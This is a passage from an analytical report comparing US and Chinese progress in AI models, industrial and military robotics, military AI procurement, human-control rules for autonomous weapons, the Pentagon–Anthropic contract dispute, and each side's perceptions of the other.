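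CAISI also combines all its test results into one score, on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4's (3^(460/200)). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

This seems to conflict with the most quoted figure in the Stanford survey, that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users pick the better of two answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's best model scored 1,464. But these scores have no natural zero, so the percentage means very little. Adding 1,000 points to both scores would reduce the lead to 1.6 percent without changing the 39-point gap. Under the standard formula, that gap means users should prefer the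 leader's answer with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 percent of the time. People giving the two models hard engineering work would notice a difference even though people chatting with them barely would.

China seemed to be closing its AI gap with the US in mid-2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. Bloomberg's analysts credited the leaner approach Chinese firms had developed while working with fewer chips. DW similarly describes a Chinese strategy of open models built on "good enough" technology.

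By December the Americans had pulled away again. Huxiu reports that the ten highest-scoring models on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Huxiu contrasts this with a gap of four points in January, but the two gaps are not directly comparable because the index now gives more weight to private questions and long, complex tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave that Chinese model 55 points on an earlier version of the index, and it must have 47 or fewer on the new one if MiniMax-M4 is China's best. Huxiu also makes a more useful comparison over little more than a month, in which the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, widening the gap from 12 points to 18.

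China's price advantage has also shrunk. In the spring, CAISI found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. By December, according to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at about $1 a task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 at about $5.

Measured in months, however, the gap may not have changed much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models at hacking. It put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the lag had broadly held. The strongest open models are mostly Chinese, so this is a fair but imperfect proxy for China's lag. The gap in ability can widen even if the lag in months holds steady, because models improve more in seven months when progress speeds up.

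The lag also depends on how much Chinese developers take from American ones. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish the abilities that Chinese companies build with their own chips, talent and data from those they derive from the United States. Companies derive abilities through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The paper also considers what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. The distinction matters for the 2040s because a country that follows closely by copying could fall further behind if the leader cut off its access, and would have less to copy if the leader stopped advancing. Nobody has measured the two parts well enough to say how large each is.

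### Robots in factories

China leads in industrial robot installations, though by a smaller ratio than the United States leads in investment. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 354,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, and almost 38,500 in the United States. These are mostly mechanical arms that weld, lift and assemble. The count excludes drones and warehouse vehicles.

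China had 2,027,000 factory robots in use in 2024, the latest year with national figures, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The United States had 393,700, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). Allowing for new installations and retired machines, China's total was probably about 2.3 million by the end of 2025.

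American factories are nonetheless more automated for their size. The IFR reports 307 robots per 10,000 factory employees in the United States and 166 in China. Two years earlier it had put China at 470, ahead of Germany and Japan. The count of workers must have changed, since China had not scrapped its robots. With about 2 million robots, a density of 166 implies 122 million factory workers, while 470 implies only about 43 million. The newer figure is much closer to the real size of China's manufacturing workforce, so China has far more room to automate than the older ranking suggested.

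Chinese companies also make most of the robots that China installs. They supplied 195,000 in 2025, a 55 percent share, down slightly from 57 percent in 2024. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that installations grew by 27 percent for foreign suppliers and 15 percent for domestic ones, contrary to the aim of China's self-reliance policy. The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029. At those rates, China would install between 430,000 and 520,000 robots in 2029.

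### Drones, humanoids and their parts

China's lead is larger in newer kinds of robot. The Chinese company DJI alone sells around 70 percent of the world's civilian drones, by most estimates. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies worldwide shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree shipped more than 5,000 and about 4,200 of them, respectively, while Tesla and Figure, the best-known American makers, shipped about 150 each.

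These humanoid numbers are a poor measure of military or even industrial strength. Most of the machines went to laboratories, exhibitions and companies collecting training data, and China's own planning agency warned in November 2025 of a bubble, with more than 150 firms making similar products. They do show who can already make thousands of complicated walking machines, and a factory that makes motors and joints for humanoids can make them for other robots.

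Control over parts may outlast any of these products:

| Component | Who leads | Where the leader is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets for motors | China, with about 94 percent of the strongest permanent magnets in 2024 (IEA) | Other countries have the ores and are building plants |
| Batteries | China, with roughly four-fifths of lithium-ion cells | Japanese and South Korean firms make comparable cells |
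| Precision gears and joints | Japan at the high end, with China gaining | Chinese makers compete mainly on price |
| Sensors | China in laser rangefinders, Japan in camera chips | Neither country leads in every type |
| Onboard AI processors | United States, mainly Nvidia | Taiwan makes the chips |

An electric motor needs strong magnets to be small and powerful, so almost every drone and robot arm uses them. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. An American robot industry could exist without China but would have trouble selling its robots. Many advanced Chinese robots, in turn, depend on processors from Nvidia, an American company.

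The United States is trying to end China's near-monopoly on rare-earth magnets, partly with public money. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price so that it could build a large magnet factory. Such a factory takes a few years to build, so the near-monopoly could be gone well before 2040 if governments keep paying for more expensive alternatives.

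### Does a shrinking workforce push China toward robots?

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the US and Chinese populations will change in opposite directions. These are its middle projections, and working age means 15 to 64.

| | 2024 | 2050 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, total | 1,419 million | 1,260 million | −11% |
| United States, total | 345 million | 381 million | +10% |
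| China, working age | about 980 million | about 750 million | −24% |
| United States, working age | about 220 million | about 230 million | +4% |

The UN's projection of China's working-age population is fairly reliable, because nearly everyone who will be over 25 in 2050 has already been born. If anything, the total is too high, since China recorded 7.9 million births in 2025, fewer than the UN had assumed, and its population fell by about 3.4 million. The American projection is less certain, because nearly all the growth depends on immigration, which has fallen sharply since the UN made the projection.

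Many analysts conclude that China must automate. The Star's *As China's population falls, 300,000-strong robot army keeps factories humming* (2025) reports their view that robots are already filling gaps left by the demographic shift. The robotics federation expects labor shortages to keep driving demand.

China is installing robots on roughly the scale needed to offset the decline in its factory workforce. A fall from 980 million to 750 million over 26 years is about 1 percent a year. If manufacturing shrinks in proportion, its 122 million workers will decline by about 1.2 million a year. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each robot in the United States replaced about 3.3 workers between 1990 and 2007. At that rate, the 354,000 robots that China installed in 2025 could do the work of almost 1.2 million people. Chinese robots may replace more or fewer workers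 than American ones did, and a growing share of new robots will soon replace worn-out machines.

It is less clear whether the shrinking workforce *causes* this. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) found in *Demographics and Automation* that countries that age faster adopt more robots, because they run short of the middle-aged workers who do most manual production. South Korea, which has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, has the highest robot density, at 1,220 per 10,000 employees. But in 2025, robot installations fell by 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany, which are both aging, and rose by 15 percent in India, whose population is growing. China's boom came with a national robotics strategy and a surge in car production, and its carmakers installed 38 percent more robots in 2025 than in 2024. For much of 2025, more than one in seven young people in China's urban labor force were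 unemployed. Aging is probably why demand for robots will stay high for decades, but industrial policy and competition explain most of what has happened so far.

The argument is weaker for the army. About 18 million people were born in China in 2016 and 7.9 million in 2025, so the number turning 18 will fall by more than half between 2034 and 2043. The PLA would still have enough potential recruits. It has about 2 million people on active duty, and if they serve four years on average, it needs 500,000 recruits a year. That is about 5 percent of the men who will turn 18 in 2034 and about 12 percent of the roughly 4.1 million who will turn 18 in 2043. Even in 2043, China will have more than twice as many 18-year-olds as the United States. The PLA would have to compete harder for educated recruits, however, and families may be less willing to lose an only child. The United States faces no comparable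 decline, yet its armed forces are also buying uncrewed systems (vehicles and weapons with no person aboard), so both militaries evidently have other reasons to want them.

### What will be left in 2040

If an asset loses a fixed share *d* of its value every year, a fraction (1 − *d*)^*t* remains after *t* years. For AI chips, 25 percent a year is a reasonable guess. Epoch AI's hardware data show performance per dollar improving by about 30 percent a year. That alone would reduce a chip's value to 1/1.3 of what it was a year earlier, a loss of 23 percent. For factories and power plants, this report assumes a loss of 4 percent a year.

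| | Chips, losing 25% a year | Factories and power plants, losing 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2040, after 14 years | 1.8% | 56% |
| 2045, after 19 years | 0.4% | 46% |
| 2049, after 23 years | 0.1% | 39% |

By 2040, today's chips will have lost almost all their value, while today's factories and power plants will still have more than half of theirs.

To see how this affects a lead, suppose one country has 100 units of compute, its rival has 10, and both buy 25 units a year. Their equal purchases cancel out, so the gap of 90 units shrinks by 25 percent a year, to 1.6 units after 14 years. Now suppose one country has 100 units of factories, its rival has 20, and both build 4 units a year. After 14 years the gap has shrunk only from 80 units to 45, and the leader still has nearly twice as much as its rival.

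A lead in compute therefore lasts only as long as a country keeps outspending its rival. If each country's spending is steady, about 90 percent of its compute at any time comes from chips added in the previous eight years, so who leads in 2045 will depend mostly on who can buy or make chips after 2037. Chip factories, data center buildings and power lines will last longer than the chips, and the United States is now building a great many data centers. China can lose its lead in manufacturing too, but the United States would have to build faster than China for decades to catch up.

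The example somewhat overstates how well factories hold their value. A plant in perfect condition can make something that nobody wants, and in a war it is a large, fixed target. Industrial robots also don't last as long as buildings. The robotics federation assumes in its statistics that a robot works for 12 years, so by its method none of the robots now in Chinese factories will be in use in 2040. But China's ability to replace them cheaply, which depends on its suppliers, engineers and power supply, would last into the 2040s.

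### Could an early AI lead compound?

The gains from using AI chips may outlast the chips themselves. A country that leads in AI could use it to design better chips, invent better training methods and earn money for the next round of investment. Some of this is already happening. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own model, Claude, has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. At OpenAI, AI agents now do 5.7 working days of work per researcher per day, up from half a day.

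Small differences in growth rates would then matter a great deal. If American capability grew by 40 percent a year and Chinese capability by 30 percent, the ratio of American to Chinese capability would nearly triple in 14 years. But if Chinese capability grew by 45 percent a year, because copying is easier than inventing, a twofold American lead would shrink to about 1.2 times over the same period. The depreciation example can't show which is more likely, because it treats each year's purchases as independent of earlier ones.

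The record so far doesn't settle whether a lead in AI compounds. If it compounded strongly, the lag should have grown between 2023 and 2025, but it stayed within the same range of months. The widening in late 2026 fits the compounding argument better, but it covers little more than a month on one index. AI has also only recently begun to do much of the research.

Manufacturing leads compound as well. Costs in many industries fall by about a fifth each time total output doubles, so the country that has made the most drones or batteries tends to make the next one more cheaply, and new suppliers set up near existing ones. The US would also need factories to turn a lead in AI into an army of robots. AI might make those factories much faster to build, but for now an American company that used AI to design a better robot would probably still order the magnets from China.

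## What military uses of AI and robots is each side building?

The American and Chinese armed forces have chosen much the same uses for AI and robots. Both want software that recognizes targets in images and sonar recordings and combines data from many sensors into a single picture. They also want uncrewed vehicles that steer themselves, swarms whose members divide up the work without colliding, and AI for attacking computer networks and defending their own. Both are also building decision-support systems, which gather and interpret data and suggest actions to a human commander. Most of these systems are closer to office software than to autonomous weapons, but they can greatly shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it.

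### From a satellite image to a missile

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The table shows how each step applies to an enemy warship.

| Step | What software can do | What a person may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flag a ship-like shape in a satellite image | Whether the shape is worth another look |
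| Fix | Match the image with radio signals to identify and locate the ship | Whether it really is an enemy warship |
| Track | Predict its course and send drones after it | Which sensors to take off other work |
| Select a weapon and a time | Rank the missiles within range | Whether to attack, and with what |
| Engage | Steer the missile and pick the ship out of the clutter | Whether to call it off, if the radio link survives |
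| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Whether to fire again |

A person might make all six decisions, only the fourth, or none. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so a missile that steers itself toward a ship chosen by a commander does not qualify. One weapon that does is the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives at any radar that switches on, which Israel was already selling to China in the 1990s. AI adds the ability to recognize targets that are not transmitting.

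Speed matters because targets move. A ship at 30 knots covers about 56 kilometers in an hour, so an hour after a satellite last saw it, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 9,700 square kilometers. After five minutes, the circle is about 67 square kilometers. The search area grows with the square of the delay, so cutting the delay by a factor of 12 cuts the area by a factor of 144.

If an officer takes two minutes to check the target, the check enlarges the search area by about 7 percent when the rest of the process takes an hour, but nearly doubles it when the rest takes five minutes. As the software gets faster, a human check will enlarge the search area proportionally more, so commanders will be under growing pressure to drop it. Continuous tracking would ease that pressure, because the missile could receive updates in flight, but it requires a large number of sensors.

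A human check can also become a formality. In 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British jet and an American one over Iraq, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken the aircraft for missiles, and the crews had seconds to decide and had learned to trust the software. Critics raised a similar concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

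### How the PLA expects to fight

China divides its military modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization gave the PLA modern ships, tanks and aircraft. "Informatization" connected them through data links and networks. "Intelligentization", the current phase, adds AI to automate operations and support decisions.

The third phase stems from how Chinese strategists picture a future war. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by CSET researchers, says these strategists expect a "system of systems" confrontation. In this view, a modern force is a network of sensors, command posts, supply hubs and weapons, and the PLA can win by disabling the parts on which the rest depend. For example, an American destroyer that has lost its satellite links may be unable to locate targets, even if the ship and its weapons are undamaged. The PLA calls this approach system destruction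 warfare, and the Pentagon believes it is probably China's main theory of how to fight.

The PLA wants to use AI to find the weak points in large networks, which requires sorting through a lot of data quickly. But intelligentization also gives the PLA new weak points, because an enemy can attack the data centers and links that networked AI depends on.

A second reason is that China's leaders do not trust their own officers. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and CSET's researchers think its leaders hope that decision-support systems will make up for inexperienced commanders.

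### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The CSET study examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, inviting Chinese companies to bid for work. The researchers picked these out of a larger collection using keyword searches and an OpenAI language model, which also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations of the ones they analyzed against the Chinese text. They left most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later papers.

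The requests cover every domain from the seabed to orbit. Most of those on targeting concern finding, fixing and tracking, the first three steps in the table. The PLA asked for software to spot camouflaged people, identify submarines by sound and work out a satellite's orbit and orientation. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. One person approving a single action by each aircraft every ten minutes would have less than 7.5 seconds per decision, so such a system would have to leave most choices to software.

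The PLA also requested non-weapon systems, including tools to predict unrest and political tension abroad from news, social media and business data. It wanted a deepfake system that could draw on material in at least ten languages, and other software to detect deepfakes. For cyber defense, it asked for a platform that would hunt for intruders, lure them with decoys and trace them to their source. One request for testing encryption mentioned what was probably a cipher that Japan's government used until 2013, and the researchers suspect that the PLA wants to read old intercepted messages. Another request, for guarding bases, listed more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses.

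These requests show what some PLA units were willing to pay for, but they don't prove that the PLA has the capabilities it asked for. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the bidders produced anything that worked or whether the PLA adopted it. Most of the budgets were small, many deadlines were only three to six months away, and no request was for a major weapon. The PLA appears to be trying many things cheaply and expecting some to fail.

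The sample also leaves out classified projects, and the public requests were aimed mainly at companies new to defense work. The researchers did not count requests by type because many were too vague, so statements about what the PLA emphasizes rest on their judgment. They also included doubtful cases. Some "algorithms" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object a sensor is looking for. Outsiders would struggle to check these decisions because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

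*China's AI Arsenal* makes a stronger claim, that the PLA "is delivering", but its example is a drone swarm that the PLA is still developing.

At the Victory Day parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and several autonomous jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones. The parade showed that China could build full-size examples of these systems, or at least realistic models. In November 2025 the Chinese air force provided stronger evidence by releasing footage of a stealth drone, the GJ-11, flying with a J-20 fighter, though outside observers don't know how well the two can fight together.

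### What the United States is building

The best-known American program is Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described immense technological and personnel challenges. By most accounts, the program had delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline, not thousands. The Pentagon then handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It also began a separate effort to buy around 300,000 small attack drones for about $1 billion, or a little over $3,000 each.

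In another reorganization in July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put uncrewed systems under a single portfolio manager, as Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management*. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the services' scattered drone programs. Each service will set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

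The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It sets targets for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by January 7 and for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law. The memo also set a December 4 deadline for the Pentagon to direct the services on career fields for robotics. These fields could matter more in the 2040s than any drone now on order, because a recruit who enters one at 20 in 2028 will be 37 in 2045, about the age of a senior sergeant.

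Part of the command's mission is to win the "cost exchange". A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed attack drone perhaps $35,000, so a defender who fires one Patriot at one Shahed spends more than 100 times as much as the attacker. In Jervis's terms, this favors offense. But cheap drones can also favor defense, because defenders could use them against the large, expensive ships of an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait.

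The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, autonomous jets that would fly with piloted fighters, carry extra missiles and take the greater risks. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril first flew in 2025.

The US military's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control is a collection of projects to link the sensors, command centers and weapons of all the services, so that an Army missile battery, for example, could fire at a ship that a Navy drone had found. One of the more mature tools is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps staffs identify and manage targets. In an earlier CSET study, Probasco found that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had occupied roughly 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

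### What the rules require of humans

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the directive has never clearly defined which levels are appropriate. Most autonomous weapons need a senior review before development and another before use, but the directive does not ban them or require a person to approve each shot.

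In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more specific draft law. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would also bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The same draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would require the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed cutting by two-thirds that year, to check that these systems work against an adapting enemy. President Trump had ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster only days before the committee finished, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

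China has not published a comparable directive. Its leaders have agreed with Washington that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and at UN talks in Geneva it has supported limits on autonomous weapons. But its papers for those talks define unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention from start to finish, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve in ways that people do not expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon it could not stop, so a ban limited to weapons that fit this definition would probably allow everything in the 2025 parade.

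### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American limits on military AI also depend on contracts with the companies that supply it. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that lawmakers had not anticipated surveillance by AI when they wrote existing law.

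According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth ordered the Pentagon in January to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. In February he told Anthropic to accept the clause within three days or the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might spy or commit sabotage. He also raised the possibility of forcing the company to supply Claude, on the ground that it was essential to national security. When Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the label.

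Courts have since ruled both for and against Anthropic. On August 27 the California court found the measures to be illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. It noted that the restrictions existed only on paper, since Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a particular use. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The majority reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology is the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will.

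Thayer (2026), supporting the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor makes operations uncertain when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander would not want to check a vendor's terms during a battle. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by switching suppliers, and both Anthropic and the California court accepted that it was free to do so.

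The argument about risk is weaker. Two judges suggested at a May hearing that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, might justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every large language model is unpredictable, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other, so distrust of the vendor is the only ground left.

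The phrase "any lawful use" also permits more than it seems to, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, which the defense secretary can rewrite. A company that accepts the clause therefore mostly leaves the limits to the Pentagon, unless Congress sets some by law.

### What holds each side back

The PLA's hardest problem to fix may be its lack of experience. Military AI needs data that is not on the internet, such as classified images of equipment and the electronic signatures of enemy radars, and the PLA lacks much of it. Exercises and patrols can supply some, but they are a poor guide to how an enemy behaves when it is trying to survive. The war in Ukraine has also shown that training operators and avoiding friendly fire on drones matter as much as the machines themselves. Decision-support systems will not easily make up for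 weak officers, because an officer who cannot judge a colleague's plan will have trouble judging a computer's.

China's large defense companies have struggled with the technology, so the PLA is turning to commercial firms. Yet many of its requests exclude companies less than three years old. It also sometimes asks for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, which export controls could make unavailable.

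The United States has more combat experience and better AI than China, but it buys weapons slowly. Even weapons for shooting down drones, which American troops badly need, have had to go through lengthy approvals. Hegseth tried to shorten these approvals in November 2026 with a memo that he then had to correct (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Congress and the White House have also tried to speed up purchasing, and the Army's new command has its own plan to do so (Myers 2026, *Army's new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition*).

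American forces are also short of munitions. In CSIS's war games of a conflict over Taiwan, the United States used up its long-range anti-ship missiles in about a week. In June 2025, it fired more than 100 THAAD missile interceptors, roughly a quarter of its stock, in 12 days of defending Israel. Better targeting software does not solve the shortage, because a force that finds more targets with the same number of missiles will run out sooner.

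These obstacles will not all last until the 2040s. The United States could build new missile factories in a few years if it paid for them, and it could settle its dispute with Anthropic quickly. China cannot gain combat experience without fighting, but the American advantage in experience will fade, since most of today's veterans will have left the service by 2045. Any estimate of how well either military would use its AI by then is a guess.

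### Why the programs look alike

Several of the PLA's ideas closely resemble American programs, *China's AI Arsenal* observes. The known examples are at different stages.

| Purpose | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap drones in large numbers | Requests to companies | Replicator and its successors, with deliveries under way |
| Jets that fly with piloted aircraft | Several types on parade, one in flight footage | Prototypes in flight since 2025 |
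| Links between sensors and weapons across services | Requests to companies | Partly in use |
| AI for targeting | Requests, mostly for finding and tracking | Maven, in use |

China may be copying American programs, but shared needs and technology could also explain the similarities. The PLA studies American forces closely, and one Chinese request looks "strikingly similar" to an American command network. However, both militaries are preparing for a war in the western Pacific, where they would have to find moving ships in a huge area and replace aircraft faster than they could train pilots. Both have also watched cheap drones destroy tanks in Ukraine. And because both draw on the same civilian technology, when image recognition improves they will start programs to spot ships in satellite photographs at about the same time, whether or not either is watching the other.

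Some of the resemblance may also come from how analysts classify Chinese work. CSET sorted Chinese requests using the Pentagon's categories for command, sensing and targeting, which makes Chinese versions of American programs easier to notice than programs with no American equivalent.

The PLA's heavy interest in detecting submarines looks like a response to American strength rather than a copy of it, and its tools for predicting foreign unrest go beyond the American decision-support programs that CSET researchers compared them with. To show that China had copied a particular program, a researcher would need Chinese documents that cite it, or a design that reproduces an American choice the PLA has no use for.

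## How does each side see the other's capabilities?

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, the Pentagon's former software chief, said that China had won the AI contest with the United States. The same year, a Chinese paper in a defense journal described China's military AI as "relatively lagging behind". Neither Chaillan nor the paper's writers could see much of the other side's work. Governments arm according to what they believe their rivals can do, so even a mistaken belief affects what both countries build. The best evidence of these beliefs is what officers, engineers and intelligence agencies publish, although all of them have reasons to slant it.

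### Chinese writing up to 2022

Both remarks appear in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, an article in Lancaster University's online repository. It covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, every one in China's largest academic database with the words for both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. Most of their writers are military officers, defense engineers, policy analysts or academics. The study combined reading every article with using software to count words and record which ones appeared next to "USA".

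Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. Chinese authors mostly write as though China is catching up. They treat the American armed forces as both a rival and a model, and some thought China also trailed Russia and Israel in putting AI to practical use.

The earliest article, from 1988, urged China to study American decision-support software with "some sense of urgency". Few others followed until 2015, when interest began to grow quickly around the time of two American events. In late 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the "Third Offset", a plan to use new technology, including AI, to preserve the American military's advantage. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China, and the following year it beat the Chinese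 champion, Ke Jie.

Go interested soldiers because, like command, it is a long contest of judgment with far too many possible moves for a computer to check them all, though a Go player, unlike a general, can see the whole board. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo works and what an army might do with the technology. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that a country can catch up in mechanization by buying equipment and in informatization by taking its time. He thought a country that falls behind in intelligentization may never catch up, because a war might come first.

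The White House published two reports on AI in October 2016. Only nine months later, in July 2017, China's State Council issued a national AI plan that some foreign analysts thought closely resembled the American reports.

The timing does not prove that American events caused the surge. Deep learning had just begun to work well, so Chinese articles about AI in medicine or banking probably multiplied in the same years. The articles themselves are better evidence, because their authors name the Third Offset and AlphaGo as reasons to hurry. But a search for those two words in titles will mostly find enthusiasts. One exception is a 2022 article by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that the PLA could end up with "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" if it built its plans on a vague idea of AI. Word counts also don't distinguish between admiration, fear and a passing reference, and 50 of the articles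 do not mention the United States.

An earlier CSET study, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, used a smaller sample but asked more precise questions. It examined 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 for arguments about how AI would affect military power and nuclear stability. The Chinese experts expected AI to make targets easier to find and hit, increase the risk of miscalculation, and make retaliation harder. Their worries included an American anti-ship missile that uses AI, software that finds and exploits flaws in computer networks, and American tools for training and decision support.

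CSET also found that the Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to pull far ahead in long-range missiles. Because CSET judged the Chinese estimates against public reporting, which leaves out secret American programs, the experts may have been less wrong than they seem, though relying on outdated figures was still a mistake.

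### PLA writing since 2024

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, reviews more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025. The journal articles come from 16 journals that the PLA publishes or that its researchers often write for. Much of this literature is about "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

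PLA authors write openly about the PLA's problems. They say it lacks realistic data, especially for underwater operations and air combat. They think commanders need to learn much more about AI, and one quoted a saying that the player matters, however good the violin is. They also worry that an enemy could feed false signals to Chinese systems or attack the power plants that supply computing centers. Others warn of "information cocoons", in which an officer overlooks whatever the software does not show him.

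Chinese military writers see the United States as a danger partly because of what AI would let it do. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology argued that a "hegemonic country" with autonomous weapons would have fewer reasons not to intervene in other regions. When Google loosened its restrictions on military uses of its AI in February 2025, an official PLA social media account criticized the decision and warned the United States against opening "Pandora's box".

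Some of this recent writing is more ambitious than the older articles. In 2025, a professor at the same university wrote of creating a "new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. Wang and colleagues think that the PLA sees AI as a rare chance to leapfrog the United States, and that China's strength in humanoid robots adds to its confidence. But these are hopes for the future, and they suggest that the PLA does not believe it is already ahead. The older and newer samples also cover different kinds of journal, so comparing them can't show how much the mood has changed.

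Wang and colleagues at RAND were struck by how little PLA authors wrote about escalation, loss of control over AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They suggest that these may be blind spots, or that the PLA may discuss such topics only in classified journals or leave them to civilians.

The choice of journals probably explains part of the silence on escalation. Most of the 16 are engineering titles such as *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, where an essay on crisis stability would be out of place. CSET's experts had discussed escalation at length a few years earlier, as had the Chinese writers whom Yuan (2026) reviews in *China and AI-Military Integration*. That review draws more on security journals and includes a 2021 article on AI and strategic stability from *PLA Daily*, the military's main newspaper. But the RAND team also searched *PLA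 Daily* and other news media for 2024 and 2025, so the subject may have become less welcome there since 2021.

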